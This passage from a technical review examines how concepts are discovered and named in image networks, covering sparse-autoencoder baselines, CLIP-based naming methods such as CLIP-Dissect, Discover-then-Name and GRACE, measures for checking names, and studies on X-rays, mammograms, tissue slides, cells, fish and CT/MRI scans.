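The second test compared trained SAEs with baselines whose encoder or dictionary stayed random, or whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. On a language model, the baselines scored close to the trained SAEs on several standard measures. The baselines scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, on interpretability as judged by another language model. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a known concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's answers.

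The results seriously challenge these measures, but some of the "random" baselines learned more than that name suggests. Their directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees, since they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a pattern that was initially perpendicular to it. Trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for making targeted changes.

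There is much less evidence for image networks. Korznikov and colleagues compared existing SAEs for four layers of CLIP with SAEs of the same design with random weights. They selected rarely active features and looked at ImageNet images that activated each one to different degrees. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers reported no scores for this comparison, so it doesn't establish how often trained features are better.

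Two results favour trained dictionaries more clearly, though both come from studies that used photographs. In Olson and colleagues' WordNet test, 479 SAE features closely matched a category, compared with only six random directions. In Li's study, matched features from different trained SAEs often had the same effect on the network, but a trained feature and the random direction matched to it never did.

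The same control would be easy to add to the tests on drawings. Olson and colleagues could train an SAE with fixed random directions on the same photographs and use its codes in their classifier. If DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch still rose by about a point, the gain would not depend on the directions the original SAE had learned.

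## How labelled images and CLIP affect the names given to concepts

A discovered concept is a cluster of segments or a direction in activation space, without a name. A person can name it from its strongest examples, but this is slow for a dictionary with thousands of entries. Automatic methods take names from outside the network being explained. Some use probe images in which people have labelled the objects, and others use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The name so chosen depends on these outside sources as well as on the concept.

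### Naming from labelled images

Network Dissection, an early method, names individual detectors. It passes a collection of labelled images through the network and marks the pixels where a detector's activation is in its top 0.5% for the whole collection. For each label, it then divides the area shared by the marked pixels and the regions people labelled by the total area the two cover. The label with the highest ratio becomes the detector's name, provided the ratio exceeds 0.04.

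Ramaswamy and colleagues applied this method to the scene classifier whose "hockey arena" class they had explained in two different ways. They named 123 detectors twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. About half received very different names with the two datasets (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix).

| Detector | Name from ADE20k (overlap) | Name from Pascal (overlap) |
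|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |

The first two pairs are compatible, but "pool table" and "horse" can't both be right unless the detector responds to two unrelated things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that only 7 of the 69 detectors responded strongly to both of their names. This check can miss such detectors because the method always marks 0.5% of the pixels. An object that covers 0.01% of a collection therefore can't score above 0.02, even if the detector responds to every example. For detector 239, "horse" scored 0.171 on Pascal and 0.011 on ADE20k. The detector may ignore the horses in ADE20k, or there may be very few of them.

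The two collections also show the same scenes differently. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how well each collection represented the training images, the researchers reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. A bird classifier reached 89.3% with probe images similar to its training images. The test takes little compute, so an analyst could run it before naming any concepts.

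All the concepts in this study came from existing lists of labels, so it doesn't test concept discovery. The result for detectors still applies to discovered concepts, because each detector stayed fixed while its name changed, and the same could happen to a discovered direction. The TCAV result, in which the two collections gave nearly perpendicular directions for the same concept, applies less well. TCAV fits its directions to labelled examples, whereas a discovery method fixes the direction before anyone names it, so different labels could change the name but not the direction.

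### How CLIP compares images with words

CLIP has an image network and a text network that produce lists of numbers of the same length. Its developers trained it on about 400 million images with accompanying text. *Discover-then-name* (Mahajan, 2026) describes the training as pulling matching images and texts together and pushing other pairs apart. A picture of a dog and the word "dog" therefore have a relatively high cosine similarity.

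CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image with the name of each class and returning the closest name. This is known as zero-shot classification. An analyst can supply any list of words, so naming a concept no longer requires labelled images.

### CLIP-Dissect: matching activations to words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP to name the detectors of other image networks:

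1. CLIP scores each probe image against every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The explained network processes the same images, and the method records each detector's average activation for each image.
3. For each detector, the method chooses the word whose CLIP scores best match the activations.

The same procedure could name a discovered direction, using its codes in place of a detector's activations.

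The third step needs a rule for what counts as a match. The best rule that Oikarinen and Weng tested gives each word the score log *F* − log *F̄*, where

*F* = Π<sub>i</sub> [1 + *w*<sub>i</sub>(*p*<sub>i</sub> − 1)]

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image *i*, out of all the words in the list. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the detector most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. A complete mismatch between the word and the top image multiplies *F* by 0.002, compared with 0.03 for the hundredth image, so the top images count most. *F̄* is the average of *F* over all the detectors in the layer, which penalises words that would suit almost any detector.

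The researchers tested the method on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each output has a known correct name. The candidate names were the 1,000 class names.

| Probe images | Correct names |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 95.0% |
| Broden (which includes ADE20k and Pascal) | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |

The network, the words and CLIP stayed the same, so the differences come from the probe images. CIFAR-100 has tiny images like those in CIFAR-10, but it also lacks many of ImageNet's subjects, so its low score may not be due to resolution alone. The matching rule also matters, since even the ImageNet photographs gave only 15.9% correct names with plain cosine similarity.

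CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet the method chose the right breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs and the right species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. It correctly named the "little blue heron" output using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Names found this way are harder to check, because someone shown only those pictures would probably reject the correct name.

Hidden detectors have no known correct names to compare against. Oikarinen and Weng found that the names were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen detectors. They warn that the method works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and may fail for specialised subjects such as astronomy.

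### Discover-then-Name: one dictionary for four datasets

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) train a sparse autoencoder to discover concepts in CLIP's own activations on CC3M, a large collection of web images. They then compare each direction in the autoencoder's dictionary with CLIP's text activations for 20,000 common words, and name the direction after the word with the highest cosine similarity. This naming step uses no probe images, but it works only because the directions and the words lie in the same space.

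The name given to a concept depends on which words are in the list, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. The concept's direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the words are "bridge" at (0.6, 0.8), "prague" at (1, 0) and "fence" at (0, 1). Their similarities to the concept are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, so the concept is named "bridge". If the list lacked "bridge", the name would be "prague", because the closest word is always chosen, even when it fits poorly.

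Rao and colleagues found two concepts that were both named "bridge". Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list of possible names gave the concepts different names. Removing "bridge" changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of those two types. An analyst who saw only the name "prague" might conclude that CLIP had learned to recognise the city.

The researchers then froze the dictionary and trained a separate linear classifier on its codes for each of four datasets. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the table compares these classifiers with ones trained on CLIP's raw activations and with zero-shot classification.

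| Dataset | Named codes | Raw activations | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.9% | 73.3% | 59.6% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 53.5% | 53.4% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 88.7% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.5% | 70.3% | 41.6% |

One dictionary therefore kept nearly all the information needed for classification, even on thumbnails, where the losses were largest. But the results provide no evidence about the names, because the classifiers use only the codes. Shuffling the names at random would leave every number in the table unchanged.

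Better evidence for the names comes from a study in which people rated how consistent each concept's strongest images from ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M were, and how well the name fitted them. The concepts scored better on both measures than CLIP's individual detectors, which CLIP-Dissect had named. Concepts whose direction was less similar to their word had less consistent images, and some concepts with consistent images still had poor names.

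Rao and colleagues also tested whether an analyst could use the concepts to change a classifier's predictions. They trained the classifier to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. When they kept only the concepts related to birds, accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Keeping only the unrelated concepts reduced it to 28.8%. To choose which concepts to keep, the researchers needed a reasonable idea of what each one represented.

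### GRACE: testing named concepts on unfamiliar classes

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) introduced GRACE in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. GRACE reverses the order of Discover-then-Name by starting with the words. Its vocabulary for photographs has 18,490 concepts, taken from machine-written captions of ImageNet pictures. GRACE uses CLIP to score each image's similarity to every concept, and a small trained network lowers the scores of less relevant concepts. GRACE then rotates the concepts' text activations to fit the image activations better, and rebuilds CLIP's activations for the image as a weighted sum of the rotated text activations. Training pushes the rebuilt activations towards the originals and preserves the similarities between images.

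The researchers tested whether this depends on seeing the right concepts in training. They split ImageNet's classes into training and test groups in five ways, each time minimizing the concepts the two groups shared. Some overlap remained because certain concepts occur in many classes. They report that accuracy on the unseen classes was very close to that of a version trained on all the classes.

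This is good evidence that the trained part of GRACE isn't tied to particular classes, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of image, because both groups consisted of ImageNet photographs and CLIP stayed the same. Results varied more on other collections of photographs. A GRACE model trained on ImageNet reduced zero-shot accuracy from 80.9% to 62.7% on food and from 63.4% to 32.1% on flowers. With a vocabulary taken from general web captions instead, accuracy on flowers fell to 25.1%.

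Some of the names are odd. The strongest concept for rickshaws was "tokyo". The concept "casio g", presumably from a brand of watch, appeared for oscilloscopes and cassette players. Peirone and colleagues treat these names as signs of bias, such as a link between objects and places. The names might also be substitutes for words missing from the vocabulary, as "prague" was for "bridge". The researchers acknowledge that the vocabulary may lack some concepts, and they don't claim that the named concepts cause CLIP's classifications.

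### When CLIP misreads a type of image

Suppose a classifier trained on sketches has a detector for zebras, but CLIP matches sketches of zebras most strongly with the word "fence". CLIP-Dissect will wrongly name the detector "fence" and give that name a high score, because the sketches that activate the detector are the ones CLIP scores highly for "fence". Scoring the name with CLIP on new sketches would appear to confirm it, because CLIP would make the same mistake.

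Inconsistent mistakes are less harmful. If CLIP matched one zebra with "fence", another with "piano" and a third with "barcode", no wrong word would fit all the top images, and the low score would be a warning.

When CLIP is also the network being explained, as in Discover-then-Name, "fence" may correctly describe how CLIP represents the sketches, even though it doesn't describe what they show. The mismatch would then be a finding about CLIP, but only someone who looked at the sketches would notice it.

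CLIP's accuracy drops sharply on small images. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of CLIP and similar models on 15 datasets. They shrank each image, then enlarged it to the model's usual input size. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy for two successors of CLIP.

| Image size before enlargement | EVA-CLIP | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 69.6% | 69.4% |
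| 64×64 | 65.2% | 62.9% |
| 32×32 | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| 16×16 | 28.1% | 23.4% |

The ResNet versions of the original CLIP were the least robust of all, and Rao and colleagues used one of these for their main tests of naming. CLIP can still do well on thumbnails when it has only a few broad classes to choose from. A larger version classified 91.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without further training, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a naming method may have 20,000 words.

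Pathak and colleagues also found that many mistakes on small images were reasonable, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle or a bubble with a balloon. Such wrong names are hard to spot because a person looking at the same blurred image might find them plausible. Sharpening the images first with any of five programs designed to restore detail made classification worse, and even the best program reduced accuracy at 32×32 from 51.2% to 48.0%.

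The classifiers that Olson and colleagues fitted to CLIP's activations were far less accurate on ImageNet-Sketch than on photographs. This suggests that CLIP's activations for sketches differ considerably from those for photographs, though it is only a rough guide to how well CLIP matches sketches with words. Greyscale photographs probably cause fewer naming problems, except with names that refer to colour.

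### Checking whether a name is right

To check a concept's name, researchers often show people the images that activate the concept most and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why this isn't enough. They imagine a detector that responds only to pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Proposed name | Activating pictures that fit the name | Pictures fitting the name that activate | Overlap |
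|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The overlap picks out "pet" because it counts two kinds of error: activating pictures that don't fit the name, and pictures that fit the name but don't activate. Counting only the first kind wouldn't rule out "animal", and counting only the second wouldn't rule out "dog" or "cat".

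Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 measures of how well a name fits a detector. They took correct labels and either deleted half of them at random or added as many false ones, then checked whether each measure's score fell. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures involved detectors that are rarely active, which is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders because their features are meant to activate rarely. The researchers also advise checking a name on different images from those used to choose it.

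Even a good measure needs reliable information about which images fit the name. If that information comes from CLIP, a name could have perfect overlap and still be wrong because CLIP mislabelled the images.

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) replaces CLIP with GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images. GPT-4.1 writes a description of a feature based on images that do and don't activate it. A judge, also GPT-4.1, then uses the description to predict which of up to 200 new images activate the feature. Half of them do, so random guessing gives an F1 score of about 50%.

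For known attributes of computer-generated faces, the best automatic descriptions scored 87.5%, almost as high as the true labels at 88.2%. Descriptions of features discovered by sparse autoencoders scored much lower, even with the best settings: about 67% for faces, 70% for tissue slides and 71% for satellite images. Some features may have had poor descriptions, and others may not correspond to anything a short phrase can describe.

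The choice of example images also affected the descriptions. Using only the most strongly activating images lowered the score for satellite images from 71.2% to 65.0%. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the most strongly activating images are often outliers and vary too little to show what a feature's examples have in common.

This check is stricter than a CLIP score because a description has to predict the activations of a separate network, but it is still partly circular. If GPT-4.1 mistook sketched zebras for fences, it could write "fence" and then apply the word to similar sketches when judging. Using a different model as the judge would help only if the two models made different mistakes.

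QuickDraw and ImageNet-Sketch both avoid the problem because they have labels that don't come from a model. If CLIP has named a concept "zebra", an analyst could measure the overlap between the drawings that activate it and the drawings labelled "zebra". These labels describe whole drawings, so people would still need to check the names for parts, such as "wheel" or "ear".

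## Concept discovery in medical and scientific images

Medical and scientific images are a good test of concept discovery beyond ImageNet because pathologists, radiologists and biologists can often tell whether a group of image patches shows something real. Blurred patches from CIFAR-10 images, by comparison, are hard for anyone to interpret. However, few experts have judged the concepts, and most studies check them against labels or with another model.

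### ACE on skin-cancer slides

*Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ACE could expose faults deliberately built into image classifiers. The researchers trained small, ResNet-like networks to distinguish cancerous from non-cancerous skin tissue, or melanoma from other skin cancers. The networks started from random weights and were not trained on ImageNet. Their inputs were 256×256-pixel tiles from stained tissue slides in two collections, an Australian one of 290 slides and an international one of 470.

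| Planted fault | What ACE returned |
|---|---|
| A red square in the corner of every cancerous tile | A cluster of red squares that counted towards "cancerous" |
| The two classes came from collections with different staining | One significant concept, with every segment from the same collection |
| No training slides with reticular dermis, a deep layer of skin | Five concepts for healthy tissue and one for cancer, compared with one and four without the fault |
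| Half the usual chance of sampling a cancerous tile | Four concepts for healthy tissue and one for cancer, compared with only cancer concepts without the fault |

The red squares were easy to see, but the staining fault was harder to spot, and the researchers confirmed it by listing which collection each segment came from. ACE still did better for this fault than a heat map, which only highlighted the lower edge of the tile. The last two faults produced such similar results that ACE could show that something was wrong but could not identify the fault. Nearly every significant concept had a TCAV score of exactly 1.0, so the scores could be used to sort the concepts by class but not to rank them.

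The evidence for the fourth fault is especially weak. The reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a test set of only ten tiles, six of them cancerous. The reported comparison also includes only one network with the fault and one without it, so retraining could explain part of the change in concepts.

The team included members of a university dermatology department but ran no formal test with pathologists. The researchers inspected the clusters themselves, knowing which fault each network had. They found the segments too small for a diagnosis and some of the explanations unintuitive. Unlike recognising stripes, recognising cell nuclei in a particular kind of surrounding tissue takes training.

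### What had to change in ACE

The grey that ACE fills in around each segment caused the most trouble. At first the concepts seemed random or meaningless, because the networks treated the outlines of the segments as evidence of cancer. The grey areas could also push TCAV scores towards the wrong class. Both problems disappeared when Sauter and colleagues trained the networks on tiles with random grey patches pasted over them. This fix has to be applied during training, so it doesn't help an analyst examine an existing network.

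The researchers also stopped enlarging the segments, because the size of a cell matters in pathology. With earlier layers, ACE had grouped segments by their position in the tile, so they took activations from a fully connected layer, which comes after the network has combined information from all positions. Averaging over positions, as the released ACE code does by default, might have solved the same problem. They chose the number of clusters by trial and error, since too many clusters gave duplicate concepts and too few mixed different concepts together.

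Parekh and colleagues attributed ACE's failure on CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw mainly to networks trained only on small images. The skin-cancer networks were also small, had no ImageNet training and distinguished only two classes, yet ACE found recognisable clusters in them once they could handle grey filling. Before that, it produced the same kind of meaningless clusters that Parekh and colleagues saw. Grey filling may therefore explain more of the earlier failure than they suspected. Resolution could still matter, because even the finest segments of a tissue tile average about 820 pixels, compared with 205 for their CIFAR-10 segments.

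### Sparse autoencoders on X-rays and mammograms

In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) fitted a sparse autoencoder to Rad-DINO, a version of DINOv2 trained further on chest X-rays. They used about 240,000 X-rays and a dictionary of 49,152 features, about 14 of which were active for each image.

A language model read the radiologists' reports for the ten X-rays that activated a feature most, and named the feature after what the reports had in common. The names included pacemakers, enlarged hearts, curved spines, body piercings and X-rays with light and dark reversed. This approach doesn't depend on CLIP's ability to read X-rays. But reports also mention a patient's history and earlier scans, so a name could describe something the images don't show.

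The researchers then had the language model write a report for each new X-ray using only the names of the features that the X-ray activated. They scored each report on whether it mentioned the right conditions, out of 14 common findings.

| Source of the report | F1 score, averaged over findings |
|---|---|
| Named features | 34.3 |
| CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays and text | 22.5 |
| Copying the report of the most similar training X-ray | 25.5 |
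| MAIRA-2, a leading specialised model | 41.6 |

This is better evidence for the names than classification accuracy would be, because shuffling the names would make these reports inaccurate. The scores still don't show which individual names are right.

One radiologist also corrected 30 reports on ten X-rays without knowing which system had written each one. The radiologist changed or deleted 76% of the sentences based on named features, 84% of CheXagent's and 80% of the copied ones. The three systems made three, eight and five clinically significant errors, respectively. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions, but the high rate of corrections shows that all three systems were far from producing usable reports.

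The researchers changed the code for two hand-picked features, pacemaker and enlarged heart, and used an image generator to draw an X-ray from the altered activations. The expected change appeared, and it disappeared when they reversed the edit, which supports the names given to those two features.

A larger dictionary did not always help. In a trial on 60 X-rays, a measure of factual accuracy rose from 29.5 with 24,576 features to 33.8 with 49,152, then fell to 32.2 with 98,304. Abdulaal and colleagues suggest that very fine-grained features are hard to describe from reports that lack the necessary detail. In pathology, *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) used only 2,048 features, a number chosen after preliminary experiments partly because the features seemed interpretable.

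*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) studied Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms and their reports. The strongest features for masses and suspicious calcifications often lined up with the regions marked in the data. Some features instead revealed confounding factors that influenced the network's decisions. Fine-tuning Mammo-CLIP on the diagnostic task separated the concepts more clearly.

### Cells under a microscope

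*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2024) explains two networks trained on microscope images with six channels, which show different parts of the cell. The networks learned by filling in hidden patches of the images, without labels or text. Many of the cells had a gene switched off, and the aim was to find features that reflected the resulting changes in appearance.

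An ordinary TopK sparse autoencoder left 7,640 of its 8,192 features almost unused. The researchers' alternative selects five features, subtracts what they explain from the activations, and repeats this up to 20 times. It left only 55 features almost unused.

The researchers also rescaled the activations before fitting the dictionary, so that untreated cells varied equally in every direction. Untreated cells vary a lot, for example as they prepare to divide, and a dictionary that minimises reconstruction error will tend to use its features for this variation. Rescaling made the effects of switching off genes stand out more, and classifiers trained on the reconstructed activations became clearly more accurate. The same step might help with other collections of very similar images, provided the analyst has a set of normal examples.

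As a first check, the researchers compared the features with 964 measurements that experts had designed for cell images. For each switched-off gene, they found the most selective feature, the one that was active much more often for that gene than for others. The discovered features were almost as selective as the experts' measurements, and the two sets tended to be selective for the same genes (correlation 0.71).

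For the second check, an expert examined five images linked to a feature associated with switching off genes that help cells stick together. The expert sorted the 124 cells in them into 93 that looked affected and 31 that looked normal. The feature's heat map was bright for all 93 affected cells and dark for 27 of the 31 normal ones.

However, the feature responded as strongly to the empty background as to the affected cells. Donhauser and colleagues think it represents the absence of the spread-out cell material that normally fills those gaps. Several other features also responded most strongly where there were no cells. The blank space here is part of the biological effect, although an analyst might dismiss such a feature as an artefact, like the blank tiles in QuickDraw drawings.

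The method worked less well for subtle changes. The reconstructed activations kept almost all the information needed to identify cell types, but lost a substantial part of the information needed to distinguish many of the genes. Some features also tracked the experimental batch. These can help reveal a flaw in the data, but they provide no information about the genes.

### Rediscovering the anatomy of fish

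A method for finding unknown patterns is hard to test because nobody has labels for those patterns. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested whether features could recover known categories that the method had not been given. They used DINOv3, a general-purpose successor to DINOv2, and dictionaries of 16,384 features.

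They first fitted the dictionaries to ImageNet photographs and tested them on the 150 labelled object classes in ADE20K. For each class, they used training labels to choose the single best feature, then measured its average precision for that class in new images. Average precision is 1 if the feature ranks every patch of the class above all other patches, and a class counts as recovered if its feature scores at least 0.3. Purity is the share of the 16 patches that activate a feature most strongly that belong to the class.

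| Method | Mean average precision | Classes recovered | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 79.5% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 61.2% |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.313 | 41.7% | 74.8% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.319 | 45.0% | 80.8% |

A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations from progressively longer portions of its dictionary, which pushes the first features to be the most general. It reconstructed activations much less accurately than PCA but recovered far more classes, so low reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a dictionary's features match recognisable things.

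The k-means results look worse than they are because a broad class such as "person" will probably be spread across many of the 16,384 clusters, so no single cluster can recover it. The high purity suggests that the clusters were fairly consistent but too narrow. ACE uses only 25 clusters within one class, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether its use of k-means is a mistake.

Without changing DINOv3, Stevens and colleagues then fitted a new dictionary to 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten body parts. The best features recovered nine of the ten parts, including heads, eyes and dorsal fins, with a mean average precision of 0.61. A general network can therefore represent specialised anatomy well, at least in photographs.

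Rare body parts were much harder to recover than common ones, which is a problem for scientific discovery because an unknown pattern may well be rare. The researchers describe their study as a test of the instrument and report no new biological discovery. Their result on rare parts agrees with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that sparse autoencoders mostly recover common directions.

### A general and a medical network on the same scans

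*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv3 with BiomedParse, a network trained on biomedical images. The researchers fitted Matryoshka SAEs to both, using 909,873 greyscale slices from CT and MRI scans. A copy of BiomedParse with random weights served as a control. For each network, they tried the same 32 combinations of sparsity and dictionary size, with dictionaries of up to 8,192 features.

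They scored a feature by the organs visible in the ten slices that activated it most:

*M* = *C* × *S*

*C* is the average overlap between the organs in each pair of slices. If one slice shows the liver, spleen and stomach, and another shows the liver, spleen and a kidney, two of the four organs appear in both, so their overlap is 0.5. *S* is 1 if only one organ appears across the ten slices, and 0 if all 121 labelled organs appear equally often.

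| Network | *M* for the ten best features, across settings | Descriptions matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.356 to 0.714 | 83 of 100 |
| BiomedParse | 0.036 to 0.394 | 70 of 100 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.038 to 0.202 | Not tested |

For the last column, a medical language model described each of the 100 highest-scoring features. A second copy of the model was then given the images and had to pick the right description out of five, so guessing would get 20 right on average.

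The general network did better on both measures. Wesp and colleagues conclude that how rich a network's representations are matters more than whether it was trained on medical data. This is a reason not to assume that a medical network will give clearer medical concepts, but the comparison covers only one pair of networks.

The score *M* also favours slices that show few organs. Ten abdominal slices showing the same 20 organs overlap perfectly, but *S* limits their score to about 0.38. DINOv3 may have scored higher partly because its best features responded to simpler parts of the body. The matching test doesn't use *M* directly, though the researchers used *M* to choose which features to test.

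BiomedParse kept more of its score than DINOv3 when only a few features were used. On tasks such as identifying organs, ten features kept 87.8% of the score obtained from all of BiomedParse's activations, compared with 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages overstate how much performance both networks kept, because random guessing already scores 0.5. Measured from that baseline, ten features kept about 73% of BiomedParse's improvement over guessing and 61% of DINOv3's.

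Good reconstruction was again weak evidence that features are meaningful. With some settings, the dictionary for the random network explained up to 91.5% of the variance in that network's activations, more than any dictionary did for DINOv3. No clinician judged the features, and the researchers describe the scans as showing normal anatomy, so the study doesn't test whether either network has clear concepts for disease.

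### Similarity networks trained on tissue

Measuring distances with a network trained on the right kind of image might also remedy ACE's problem with similarity. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested this idea without using ACE or sparse autoencoders.

Researchers grouped the activations of UNI, a network trained on tissue slides, and generated an artificial image to represent each group. Four pathologists labelled each image as one of nine types of bowel tissue. The researchers also labelled the images automatically, by finding the most similar real images. They measured similarity with DreamSim and four versions of LPIPS, one based on AlexNet and three based on the tissue-trained networks UNI, H-optimus-0 and Prov-GigaPath.

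Agreement between the pathologists was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 for real tissue images. DreamSim matched their judgments better than LPIPS did, though its agreement varied more between pathologists. On images of different cancers, LPIPS with Prov-GigaPath was among the best measures, but the ranking changed with the set of cancers. Training on tissue images therefore helped in some cases but did not consistently beat DreamSim, which was tuned on everyday pictures.

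Agreement with the pathologists depended heavily on how the researchers calculated distance. They also tried Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image with a whole class and accounts for how much that class varies, but its agreement was close to zero with all three tissue networks. Training a network in the right field is therefore not enough to make its distances match expert judgement. Gustav and colleagues suggest adjusting similarity measures to fit pathologists' judgements.

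### Whether any study changes only the pretraining

None of these studies compares networks that differ only in the images used to train them. Wesp and colleagues come closest, but DINOv3 and BiomedParse also differ in design, training method and number of activations. Their random control keeps the design fixed, but it compares training with no training, so it can't show the effect of training on medical images instead of photographs. In Gustav and colleagues' study, AlexNet differs from the tissue networks in design. Its version of LPIPS also uses weights fitted to human judgements, while the tissue networks' versions weight all activations equally.

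Network size can affect the results. Stevens and colleagues fitted dictionaries of the same size to three sizes of DINOv3, all trained to imitate the same larger network. Mean average precision on ADE20K was 0.20 for the smallest, 0.31 for the middle one and 0.32 for the largest. A gap between two networks of different sizes therefore can't be attributed to their training images alone.

Comparing scores across studies doesn't solve the problem either, because each study used different images and checked the features in a different way. The networks trained in a single field gave useful features for X-rays, mammograms and cells, and DINOv3 did so for fish and body scans.

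Rad-DINO is DINOv2 with further training on X-rays, which makes it convenient for the missing comparison. Researchers could fit the same kind of sparse autoencoder to both networks, using the same X-rays, and ask radiologists to judge the features without knowing which network they came from. A third version of DINOv2, given the same amount of further training on ordinary photographs, would show whether any improvement came from the X-rays or just from more training.
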